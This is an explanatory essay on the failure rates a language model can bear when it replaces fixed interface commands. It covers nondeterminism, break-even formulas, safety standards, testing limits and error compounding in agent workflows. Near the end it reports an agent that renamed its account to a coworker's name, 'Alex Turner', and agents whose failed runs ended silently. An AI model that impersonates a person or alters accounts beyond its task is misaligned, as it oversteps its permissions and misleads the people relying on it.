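# How reliable a model must be before it replaces a fixed interface action

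## What changes when a model replaces a fixed command

Most software works through commands whose effects a programmer set in advance. A button saves the file or a menu entry sorts the column, and it does the same thing every time. A large language model, a program trained on text to predict which words come next, can now replace such a command. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, and the model selects the action. This gives users more flexibility, but identical requests may lead to different actions, and the model may misinterpret any of them. Anyone who replaces a command with a model has to decide how much inconsistency and error is acceptable.

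A wall switch, for example, turns off the kitchen light by breaking a circuit. This fails when a contact sticks or, more often, when someone presses the wrong switch in a row of three. The person is usually standing in the kitchen and sees that the light is still on.

A rule-based voice command adds two steps. Speech software turns the sound into text, and a program compares the text with stored patterns such as "turn off the" followed by a device name. Once the text matches a pattern, the outcome is as fixed as the switch's. The command can fail before then if the software transcribes "kitchen light" as "chicken light", or if the person uses a phrase that no pattern covers, such as "kill the kitchen light". The program then usually does nothing and reports that it did not recognize the command, so the failure is irritating but easy to notice.

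Several makers of voice assistants have since adopted a language model, which receives the text and a description of the house. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions: the devices in each room with their current states and permitted ranges, the methods the model may call, and an order to return "error_input" for any device that does not exist. The model writes a command, and ordinary software executes it.

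When a model replaces a fixed command, "kill the kitchen light" works, but new failures appear. Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, gave three small models an imaginary home with one light in the living room and another on the balcony. Told to "turn off the light", all three switched off the living-room light, though the request didn't specify which one. Asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that the home didn't have, two models reset the living-room thermostat and the third wrote a command for the missing device. Software can catch that last error by checking the command against a list of devices, but it can't catch the others because those commands were valid and the models had misread the request.

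These models had at most seven billion parameters, small enough to run at home and far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their error rate is weak evidence of how often a current assistant would fail, but the kinds of error they made are more relevant. The benchmark *SimuHome* (2025), which tested 18 models including larger commercial ones, also lists operating the wrong device and misreading the user's goal, and adds failing to notice that a request contradicts the state of the home.

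### The terms

A *fixed action* is an interface action whose effect follows from explicit rules, so the same input in the same state gives the same result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write this as s₍ₖ₊₁₎ = fₖ(sₖ, xₖ), where the current state s and the input x determine the next state. A toggle button is fixed even though it turns the lamp on one time and off the next, because the lamp starts in a different state each time. A *model-driven action* is one that a language model interprets, chooses or carries out, and it may differ between identical requests.

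The *per-action failure rate* is the share of actions that do not do what the user asked, so a valid command sent to the wrong lamp counts as a failure. A *silent failure* is one the user does not notice when it happens. For example, someone upstairs who asks for the kitchen light to be turned off and hears a confirmation may not find out until the next morning that the light stayed on.

The *reliability threshold* is the highest failure rate at which the model-driven action is still preferable to the fixed one, for a stated task and a stated cost of error. It also accounts for the fixed action's failures, such as when someone presses the wrong switch or uses a phrase that no pattern covers. The threshold varies by task. A cook with wet hands may accept a light command that fails one time in twenty, but nobody would accept that failure rate from a front door lock.

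### Same output, right output, expected output

People often use "reliable" for three different properties: giving the same output each time, giving the right output, and behaving as the user expects. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A model that misreads a request the same way every time is consistent but wrong, like a spreadsheet formula with a misplaced cell reference. As *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) puts it, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement". *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two model-based checkers, which judged whether a banking assistant was permitted to act in 108 constructed situations, three times for each. The more consistent checker repeated its own verdict 98.7% of the time but matched the written rules in 54.5% of its decisions. The other repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time and matched the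 rules in 82.6% of its decisions.

Conversely, a model can take different actions each time and still reach the correct answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models use search tools to answer 200 questions ten times each, and sorted the questions by how many different sequences of actions each model took. Depending on the model, 8–38% of questions produced four or more sequences and a correct majority answer. On 5.5–10%, the model took at most two sequences and its majority answer was marked wrong, though some of these answers were correct but spelled in a way the scoring missed. Consistency was still a useful sign of accuracy. Models answered questions with few sequences correctly 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% for questions with many. But 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were consistent ones. A user who doubts such an answer and asks again will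 probably get the same mistake.

Mandl and colleagues count two results as equivalent when they agree on every property that the next step uses. For the kitchen light, those properties are which lamp changed and to what state, so the wording of the confirmation can vary freely.

*Predictability* is how well a user can tell in advance what the system will do or when it will fail, and it is separate from accuracy. If an electrician connects a switch to the wrong lamp, the switch is wrong every time, but the household learns this in one evening and adjusts. A model that picks the right lamp 99 times in 100 is correct far more often, but its owner can't tell which request it will get wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and measured predictability by asking each to rate its own confidence after a task. In recent models,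 average confidence was closer to the actual success rate. Recent models were also generally better at telling their individual successes from failures on a customer-service test, but not on a test of general assistance. This measure is narrower than predictability to the user, who can't benefit from a confidence score unless the interface displays it.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that at each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then usually draws one token using a pseudo-random number. That token is added to the text, and the next step continues from there. If a command could begin with "living" at 60% or "balcony" at 40%, a single draw decides which light goes off,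 and it will be the balcony light four times in ten.

Developers can often turn off this random sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the decoder always takes the most probable token. In theory, the model then always gives the same output for the same input, but the same request to the same service can still produce different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the main cause of this nondeterminism to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the arithmetic routines split those sums differently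 depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore shift the last digits of the scores and change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab substituted routines that keep the order of addition the same at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for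 SGLang, a program for running models, that builds on this work.

Both birthplaces are true, so the count of 80 measures how much the answers vary, not how often they are wrong. It also comes from answers of 1,000 tokens, whereas a command to a lamp needs perhaps a dozen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical effects are negligible for tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A clear request for the kitchen light should therefore produce the same command nearly every time, but if the request is an ambiguous "turn off the light", a busy server could change which room's light the model turns off. Models that write long reasoning before they act are more exposed to these effects, even when the final command is short. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early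 in the reasoning can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

Server load is only one reason the same request can produce different answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent each request alone to rule out variation in batching, and still found differences when the server reused stored work from an earlier request. Setting the temperature to zero may not reduce the variation. Across 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that success rates varied between repeats at least as much at temperature zero as at higher settings. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models do not let the user set a temperature. The input can also change without the user's knowledge, because the system adds the time of day, a newly retrieved document or the memory of an earlier conversation to the same typed words.

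### Four degrees of replacement

"Replacing a command with a model" covers arrangements that leave very different amounts to the model.

| What the model does | What the user supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets the request | The action and its values, in free wording | "Kill the kitchen light" |
| Fills in the arguments | The action, with some values left open | "Make it a bit warmer" |
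| Chooses the action | A goal | "It's too bright to watch the film" |
| Runs a whole workflow | A final outcome that takes many actions | "Get the house ready for the night" |

When a model only interprets a command, the user can check the result against the words spoken. When it also fills in arguments, it is less clear what counts as correct. Masood and colleagues tested models on the request "make it a bit warmer" at 21°C. Two of the models set 22°C, which the researchers marked as correct, and a third set 24°C. The researchers' own system, designed to avoid such errors, chose 26°C. All of these settings are warmer, and the right one depends on a preference the user didn't state.

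Letting a model choose the action appears riskier than letting it fill in the details. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office tasks, ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for passing them the same arguments. When the order of tools was consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Variation in arguments had no significant link with failure, but many of the variations were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a contact search that ignores capitals. The result may not hold for actions such as bank transfers, where a different argument can mean sending the wrong amount.

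A *workflow* is a sequence of actions that must together produce one result, and an *AI agent* is a model in a loop that lets it plan, act, look at the outcome and act again. One complete attempt by an agent is a *run*. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and graded the records the agents left behind. Many failed runs had made a series of valid changes and ended without an error message. Someone who uses a command to turn on a lamp can see whether it worked, but an agent's user often sees only its closing message, so silent failure becomes a much larger part of the problem. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the required reliability rises with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable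 on its own.

### Counting repeated success

A model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so researchers repeat the task and report two figures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Pass^k*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k came from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Pass^k suits customer service and most interface commands, where every attempt takes effect and the user wants it to work each time.

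If runs are independent and a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k = pᵏ. Researchers compute these for each task and then average. Suppose an assistant always succeeds at "turn off the kitchen light" and succeeds half the time at "make it a bit warmer". Its average success rate on a single run is 75%. With two runs, the second request has a 75% chance of at least one success and a 25% chance of two. Averaged over both requests, pass@2 is 87.5% and pass^2 is 62.5%. Squaring the 75% average would give 56%, which is too low because all the failures fall on one request.

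The number of trials, k, also matters. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and a different one with probability 0.1 will look perfectly consistent in 73% of tests with three trials and in about 43% of tests with eight.

The figures also show how failures are distributed across tasks. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have gotten only about 0.03% of them right every time. The model was dependable on nearly half the tasks, and its failures were all on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single runs. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results varied between runs on 78% of the tasks. A designer can look for the tasks that Claude Opus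 5 always gets right and hand over only those, but there are few such tasks for Qwen3.8-27B.

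## Calculating the failure rate an action can bear, and proving it by testing

To decide whether a model should take over an action, the designer needs to know the model's measured failure rate, the benefit of a success, and the harm from a failure.

### The break-even rate

Let s be what the model-driven action saves over the fixed one on each use, in seconds or dollars, and let C be the average cost of a failure. If a share p of actions fail, the average gain per use is s − pC. The model is worth using as long as p stays below the break-even failure rate:

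p* = s / C

The cost C depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failure. If users notice a share n of failures and repair each at a cost R, and each unnoticed failure leads to a loss L, then C = nR + (1 − n)L.

Suppose, for illustration, that a command files an email 4 seconds faster than dragging it to a folder. When the model picks the wrong folder, the user always notices and spends 20 seconds fixing the mistake. The command breaks even when 4/20, or 20%, of requests fail, because over 100 uses the user saves 400 seconds and loses 400 seconds to 20 repairs. The 20 seconds must include everything the failure adds, such as finding the email again and moving it by hand.

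Suppose a firm replaces a payment form with a model that reads the invoice and sends the money, which saves 0.50 dollars of staff time per payment. Staff notice nine in ten errors and correct them for 5 dollars each, while each error they miss costs 300 dollars. The average failure then costs 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 34.50 dollars, so the firm breaks even at a failure rate of 0.50/34.50, or about 1.4%.

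Unnoticed errors account for 30 of those 34.50 dollars. The break-even rate would fall to about 0.8% if staff missed a fifth of the errors instead of a tenth, and rise to about 6.3% if they missed one in a hundred. Making errors easier to see could therefore help this firm as much as buying a far more accurate model.

Both examples assume the fixed action never fails. If it fails at a rate f, and its failures are as bad as the model's, the model is preferable while p is below the reliability threshold, f + s/C. So s/C is the tolerable *excess* failure rate. If people drag 2% of their emails to the wrong folder, the filing command can fail up to 22% of the time.

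If the fixed action is as quick as the model, s is zero and so is the tolerable excess. For example, saving a document takes one click, so a model that saves it on request no faster than that can't fail more often than the button does. If the model takes 3 seconds longer and each failure wastes 20 seconds, it would have to fail 15 percentage points less often than the button, which is possible only if the button fails at least 15% of the time.

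The saving also depends on the user, so the same model can be a good replacement for only some of a program's users. Someone who knows the keyboard shortcut for a command may save nothing by describing it. A newcomer who would otherwise search the menus for a minute might save 55 seconds and lose 80 to a failure, which puts the break-even failure rate near 70%.

### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

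The formula adapts a rule from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) for software that acts on its own initiative. Horvitz's program, LookOut, worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook. It read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Horvitz trained the estimator on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

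Horvitz assigned a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each of four outcomes: the user wants the help or doesn't, and the software acts or doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, then

- acting has expected utility p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- not acting has expected utility p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The two are equal at one value of p, and the software should act only above it.

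Horvitz's p is the probability that the user has a goal, but a user who types a command plainly has one. For commands, the break-even formula comes from replacing "wanted" with "the model does what the user asked" and "wait" with "use the fixed action". If the fixed action has a utility of zero, a success by the model s, and a failure s − C, the two options have equal expected utility at a model success rate of 1 − s/C, or a failure rate of s/C.

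LookOut applied its threshold to each message separately, whereas the break-even rate applies to the average over all uses. The difference matters when software can tell which requests the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose the payment model fails on 5% of invoices, well above its 1.4% limit, and the firm loses about 1.22 dollars per payment by using it. Suppose also that the model fails on 41% of the tenth of invoices with unusual layouts, but on only 1% of the rest. If software can recognize the unusual invoices and send them to the old form, the firm gains about 0.15 dollars on each of the others. However, the confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues collected suggest that models recognize hard cases unevenly.

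Horvitz also gave the software the option of asking first, which adds a second threshold. For the payment step, suppose a confirmation question costs 0.20 dollars of staff time and catches every error, and staff use the form whenever an error is caught. The model should then pay without asking if its chance of failure is below about 0.6% and ask first if it is between 0.6% and 60%. Staff should go straight to the form if it is above 60%. The middle range is this wide only if people catch every error, which is optimistic.

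The thresholds change with the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task and less disruptive on a large screen. The software's failure to help matters more when the user is in a hurry. LookOut let people enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz put as much effort into limiting the harm from failures as into making them rare. When LookOut couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the likely week, and even a wrong guess left the user near the right place. If a failure still leaves the user ahead, then C is smaller than s and no failure rate is too high. Horvitz also anticipated the case of zero saving in the first of his twelve principles, that automation should offer "genuine value over solutions attainable with direct manipulation", meaning buttons, menus and dragging.

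### What the formula leaves out

An average loss of 300 dollars per unnoticed error could mean that every such error costs 300 dollars, or that 999 out of 1,000 cost nothing and one costs 300,000. The formula gives the same result for both, but a small firm might not survive the second. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

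Rare losses are also hard to include in the formula. Suppose 1% of payments fail, a tenth of those failures go unnoticed, and one in 1,000 of the unnoticed ones is ruinous. That is one ruinous error per million payments. A firm that estimates L from its first 10,000 payments will almost certainly see none, and will therefore set its break-even rate too high.

The formula also includes only the costs that someone chooses to enter. If the firm saves $0.50 and a supplier waits a month for money sent to the wrong account, the supplier's loss belongs in L, but the firm has little reason to include it.

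The calculation also leaves out predictability. A user who can't tell which requests will fail has to check all of them, which reduces s. If filing an email by request saves 4 seconds and checking the folder takes 3, the saving drops to 1 second and the break-even rate drops from 20% to 5%. If the model only confuses two folders with similar names, the user can check those and trust the rest, even if the overall failure rate is the same.

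### What a percentage means in use

Someone who gives 20 commands a day to a model that fails 1% of the time will meet a failure about every five days. At 0.1%, failures would come about every fifty days, and at 20%, the break-even rate for the filing command, four times a day. At the break-even rate, the user loses no time overall but has four misfiled emails to deal with every day, so they may well give up on the command at a failure rate far below 20%. A workflow that chains many such actions will fail more often than any one of them.

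An error too rare for any one customer to worry about can be routine for the company that supplies the software. If a million users each give 20 commands a day, a 1% failure rate means 200,000 failures a day, and an error that happens once in a million commands happens 20 times a day.

### Numerical limits in safety standards

Engineers in other fields have long set numerical limits on tolerable failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508, is the general standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest, and has separate tables of failure limits for functions that act rarely and those that act often.

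The dividing line is one demand a year, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). A valve that shuts off a pipeline when the pressure climbs too high might act less often than that, so its limit is a probability of failing when the plant needs it. For a function that acts more often, or that keeps equipment safe continuously, the limit is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A wall chart from the manufacturer PR electronics, which cites the related process-industry standard IEC 61511, gives these ranges:

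| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Secondary summaries sometimes misstate these figures. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* prints the on-demand ranges under a "per hour" heading, which makes SIL 4 look 10,000 times less strict than its actual hourly range. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which matches neither the on-demand limit nor the hourly one.

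For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration ties the limit to the harm a failure would do. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these orders of magnitude:

| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard, other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
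| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ |

Applying a row directly to office software would be misleading, if only because of the units. SIL 1 allows a function to fail on up to one demand in ten. At one demand a year, that means at most one failure every ten years on average, but a command that someone uses 20 times a day would fail twice a day at the same rate. The aviation limits can mislead in the other direction. If someone uses 20 commands in an eight-hour day and 1% fail, that is 0.025 failures an hour, or 25 times the limit for a minor failure. Yet an aircraft engineer would probably put a misfiled email in the class with no limit at all, along with faults in the passenger entertainment system.

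The numbers also come from particular kinds of harm. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the 10⁻⁹ as a target of one accident per 10 million flight hours, divided among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Office software has no agreed accident rate to divide in this way. The scope statement of IEC 61508, reproduced by GlobalSpec, leaves the required level to committees for each industry.

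Aviation regulators don't rely on the number alone either. According to the FAA, meeting it provides some evidence of safety but not necessarily enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must eliminate significant silent failures, which aviation engineers call latent, as far as is practical. The agency doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew mistakes, so it asks manufacturers to verify that the crew will recognize a warning and have time to respond. For an office designer, the 10⁻⁵ is the least useful part of this approach. Setting stricter limits for worse outcomes makes sense in an office too, as does preventing any single error from causing the worst of them.

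### How many trials support a claimed rate

Once a designer has a threshold, someone has to show that the model meets it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from the probability of failure over n inputs. If each input fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

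Suppose a supplier claims a failure rate under 0.1%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a test of 3,000 commands would finish without a failure about 5% of the time, and a worse model would pass even less often. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is 3 divided by the rate:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
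|---|---|
| Under 20% (the filing command) | 14 |
| Under 10% | 29 |
| Under 1.4% (the payment step) | 213 |
| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums. If one trial fails, the payment step needs about 340 trials instead of 213, and the 0.1% claim needs about 4,700.

Small demonstrations prove little. Five successes out of five support only a success rate above about 55%, because a model that succeeds 55% of the time will pass that demonstration once in twenty attempts. Littlewood and Strigini instead calculate the expected success rate after n successes in n trials, for an observer with no other knowledge, as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 86% for five out of five. That is a best guess, while 55% is the lowest rate still plausible after the test. Someone deciding whether to let a model make payments should use the lower number.

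They also show that software that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of lasting the same period again, if nothing else is known about it. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 commands without an error, the odds are roughly even that the next 3,000 will also be free of errors. Someone who gives 20 commands a day takes about five months to give 3,000.

These figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Trials of a model often aren't independent, because its failures tend to fall on particular requests. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of users' requests and never on the rest. A tester who picks 100 requests at random and runs each 30 times has 3,000 trials, but has a 37% chance of picking none of the bad requests and seeing no failures. With 3,000 different requests, that chance is practically zero. Repeating each request still helps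 find those that fail only sometimes, but the repeats provide no new evidence about other requests.

A test set made by paraphrasing the same hundred requests would not fully resemble real use, because it would miss failures that appear when the structure of the task changes. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reworded agents' instructions and also changed their working environment, for instance by renaming functions in a program or adding decoy tools. Agents that coped with new wording were often brittle when the structure changed.

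The tester also needs a way to decide whether each trial succeeded. For a lamp, software can compare the lamp's state with the intended one. For a summary or a reply to a customer, a human or another model has to judge the result, and if that judge misses errors, a model that fails too often can still pass the test.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence, and that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or a tool needs to test the affected parts again, even when the change fixes a failure that the test found, because the fix may introduce a new one. Running 3,000 trials of a 3-second lamp command takes two and a half hours, so a developer can repeat them with every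 update, but 3,000 trials of a 20-minute workflow take 1,000 hours of running time.

### Where testing runs out

No realistic amount of testing can prove that a system meets the strictest limits on failure rate. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester would expect to wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

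One workaround they considered was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one test program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, reaching a given average time between failures took 22 times that long in testing early on, and 70 times as long later.

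Another idea is to have several versions of a program vote. If three versions failed independently, each on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. A designer who asks a model three times and takes the majority answer has the same problem. Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their failure rates can't be multiplied.

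Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester could expect to reach the one-in-a-billion level in 16 days. A model behind a rarely used command also acts rarely, but at 3 seconds per test it would need about 16 months, and every answer would still need checking.

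In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test setup and the judging of results could be trusted. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, below which no failure rate could be proved. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone can pay for.

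Testing is practical for most interface commands, since a developer can test a break-even rate of 1% in an afternoon with a few hundred well-chosen requests. It becomes difficult when one failure can do great damage. Suppose the payment model still saves 0.50 dollars, but any failure could send 100,000 dollars to the wrong account. The break-even rate is then 0.0005%, and supporting it would take about 600,000 different payments without an error. If ordinary software refuses any payment above 300 dollars, a failure can cost at most 300 dollars, the break-even rate rises to about 0.17%, and 1,800 trials are enough.

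## How failures add up over many steps

A failure rate that is acceptable for one action can be far too high for a sequence. The email command in the last section breaks even at a failure rate of one in five. A workflow that needed five such commands to work in a row would succeed only about a third of the time.

### The independent-step rule

Suppose a workflow has n steps. Each succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and one failed step spoils the result. The chance that the first two steps both succeed is p × p, the chance that the first three do is p × p × p, and the chance that the whole workflow succeeds is

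S = pⁿ

This is the formula for pass^k, with n different steps in place of k attempts at one task. Solving it for p gives the success rate each step needs, and solving it for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to a given level:

p = S^(1/n)

n = ln S / ln p

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 69-step workflow fails slightly more often than it succeeds (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 68.97). For a 20-step workflow to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.74% of the time (0.95^(1/20)), which is about one failure in 390 steps.

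| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

When failures are rare, dividing the workflow's tolerable failure rate by the number of steps gives approximately the failure rate each step can have. If a 20-step workflow can fail 5% of the time, this gives 0.25% per step, while the exact figure is 0.26%.

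How far the break-even failure rate falls depends on how one error affects the other steps. Suppose someone files 20 emails by request and saves 4 seconds on each. If a misfiled email takes 20 seconds to repair and doesn't affect the other 19, the break-even rate stays at 20%. But if one mistake means redoing all 20 filings, at 20 seconds each, the repair takes 400 seconds, while the batch saves only 80. The user then breaks even when 20% of batches fail, which allows each filing to fail only 1.1% of the time.

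The multiplication assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that one step doesn't affect the next, and that nobody corrects errors. Real workflows can break each of these assumptions, which can make the actual success rate higher or lower than the calculated one.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose half of an assistant's tasks have steps that never fail, and the other half have steps that succeed 90% of the time. The average step succeeds 95% of the time, and multiplying that rate over 20 steps predicts that 36% of 20-step tasks will succeed. But the easy tasks always succeed and the hard ones succeed 12% of the time, so the overall success rate is 56%.

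Whenever tasks differ like this, multiplying the average per-step success rate by itself for each step underestimates how often long workflows succeed. Working backwards from a long workflow's success rate can likewise overestimate how reliable the model is at single actions. From the 56% result alone, a tester would calculate that each step succeeds 97.1% of the time, when the true average is 95%.

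Differences in difficulty also make the assistant seem to become more reliable as it works, even though no task gets easier. In this example, 5% of runs fail at the first step. By the twenty-first step, most runs on hard tasks have already failed and 89% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so only 1.1% fail at that step.

Differences this large occur in practice, as in Claude Opus 5's results on the business tasks described earlier.

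### Errors that lead to more errors

A step can succeed but leave something behind that makes later steps harder, such as a duplicate of the file the agent is editing. Suppose that in a tidy workspace each step has a 1% chance of failing and a 5% chance of leaving a duplicate. After a duplicate appears, each later step has a 10% chance of failing, because the agent may open the wrong copy.

A tester who tries each step in a clean workspace measures 99% success and predicts that 82% of 20-step workflows will succeed, but only about 50% do. About 29% of runs finish without ever creating a duplicate, and another 21% create one but still finish. Testing the steps separately can't reveal the problem, because each test starts with a clean workspace.

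### A model of recovery

Agents and their users also repair mistakes. A small model with three states shows how much this can matter:

- *Sound:* the work so far is correct.
- *Contaminated:* the work contains an error that someone could still remove.
- *Failed:* nobody can rescue the result any more.

Every run starts sound. At each step, an error enters a sound run with probability e. A contaminated run becomes sound again with probability r, fails for good with probability d, and otherwise stays contaminated. The shares of runs in the first two states after each step are

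sound(n + 1) = (1 − e) × sound(n) + r × contaminated(n)

contaminated(n + 1) = e × sound(n) + (1 − r − d) × contaminated(n)

A run succeeds only if it is sound when it ends. Without repair, r is zero and the model reduces to the independent-step rule. The figures below assume an error rate of 1% per step and a 10% chance per step that a contaminated run fails permanently.

| Chance of repair per step | Success at 20 steps | At 100 steps | At 500 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
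|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 10% | 88% | 60% | 8% | 137 |
| 50% | 95% | 84% | 43% | 413 |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 60% | 690 |

Raising the repair rate from zero to 50% adds 14 percentage points to the success rate of a 20-step run and 47 points to that of a 100-step run. Given enough steps, an error is either repaired, at rate r, or becomes fatal, at rate d, so the chance that it becomes fatal is d / (r + d). If e is the error rate, each step of a long run therefore has a chance of about e × d / (r + d) of introducing an error that becomes fatal. With a 10% repair rate, half of the errors become fatal, so at 100 steps repair helps about as much as halving the error rate.

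Errors that enter just before the end of a run can't be repaired in time. Even at a 50% repair rate, 1.4% of 100-step runs finish with an error in the result the user receives. These failures are silent unless someone checks the result.

These rates are illustrative, but there is evidence that errors can stay in an agent's work for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The earliest fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared after another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

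Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed to ask a coworker named Alex Turner a question. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

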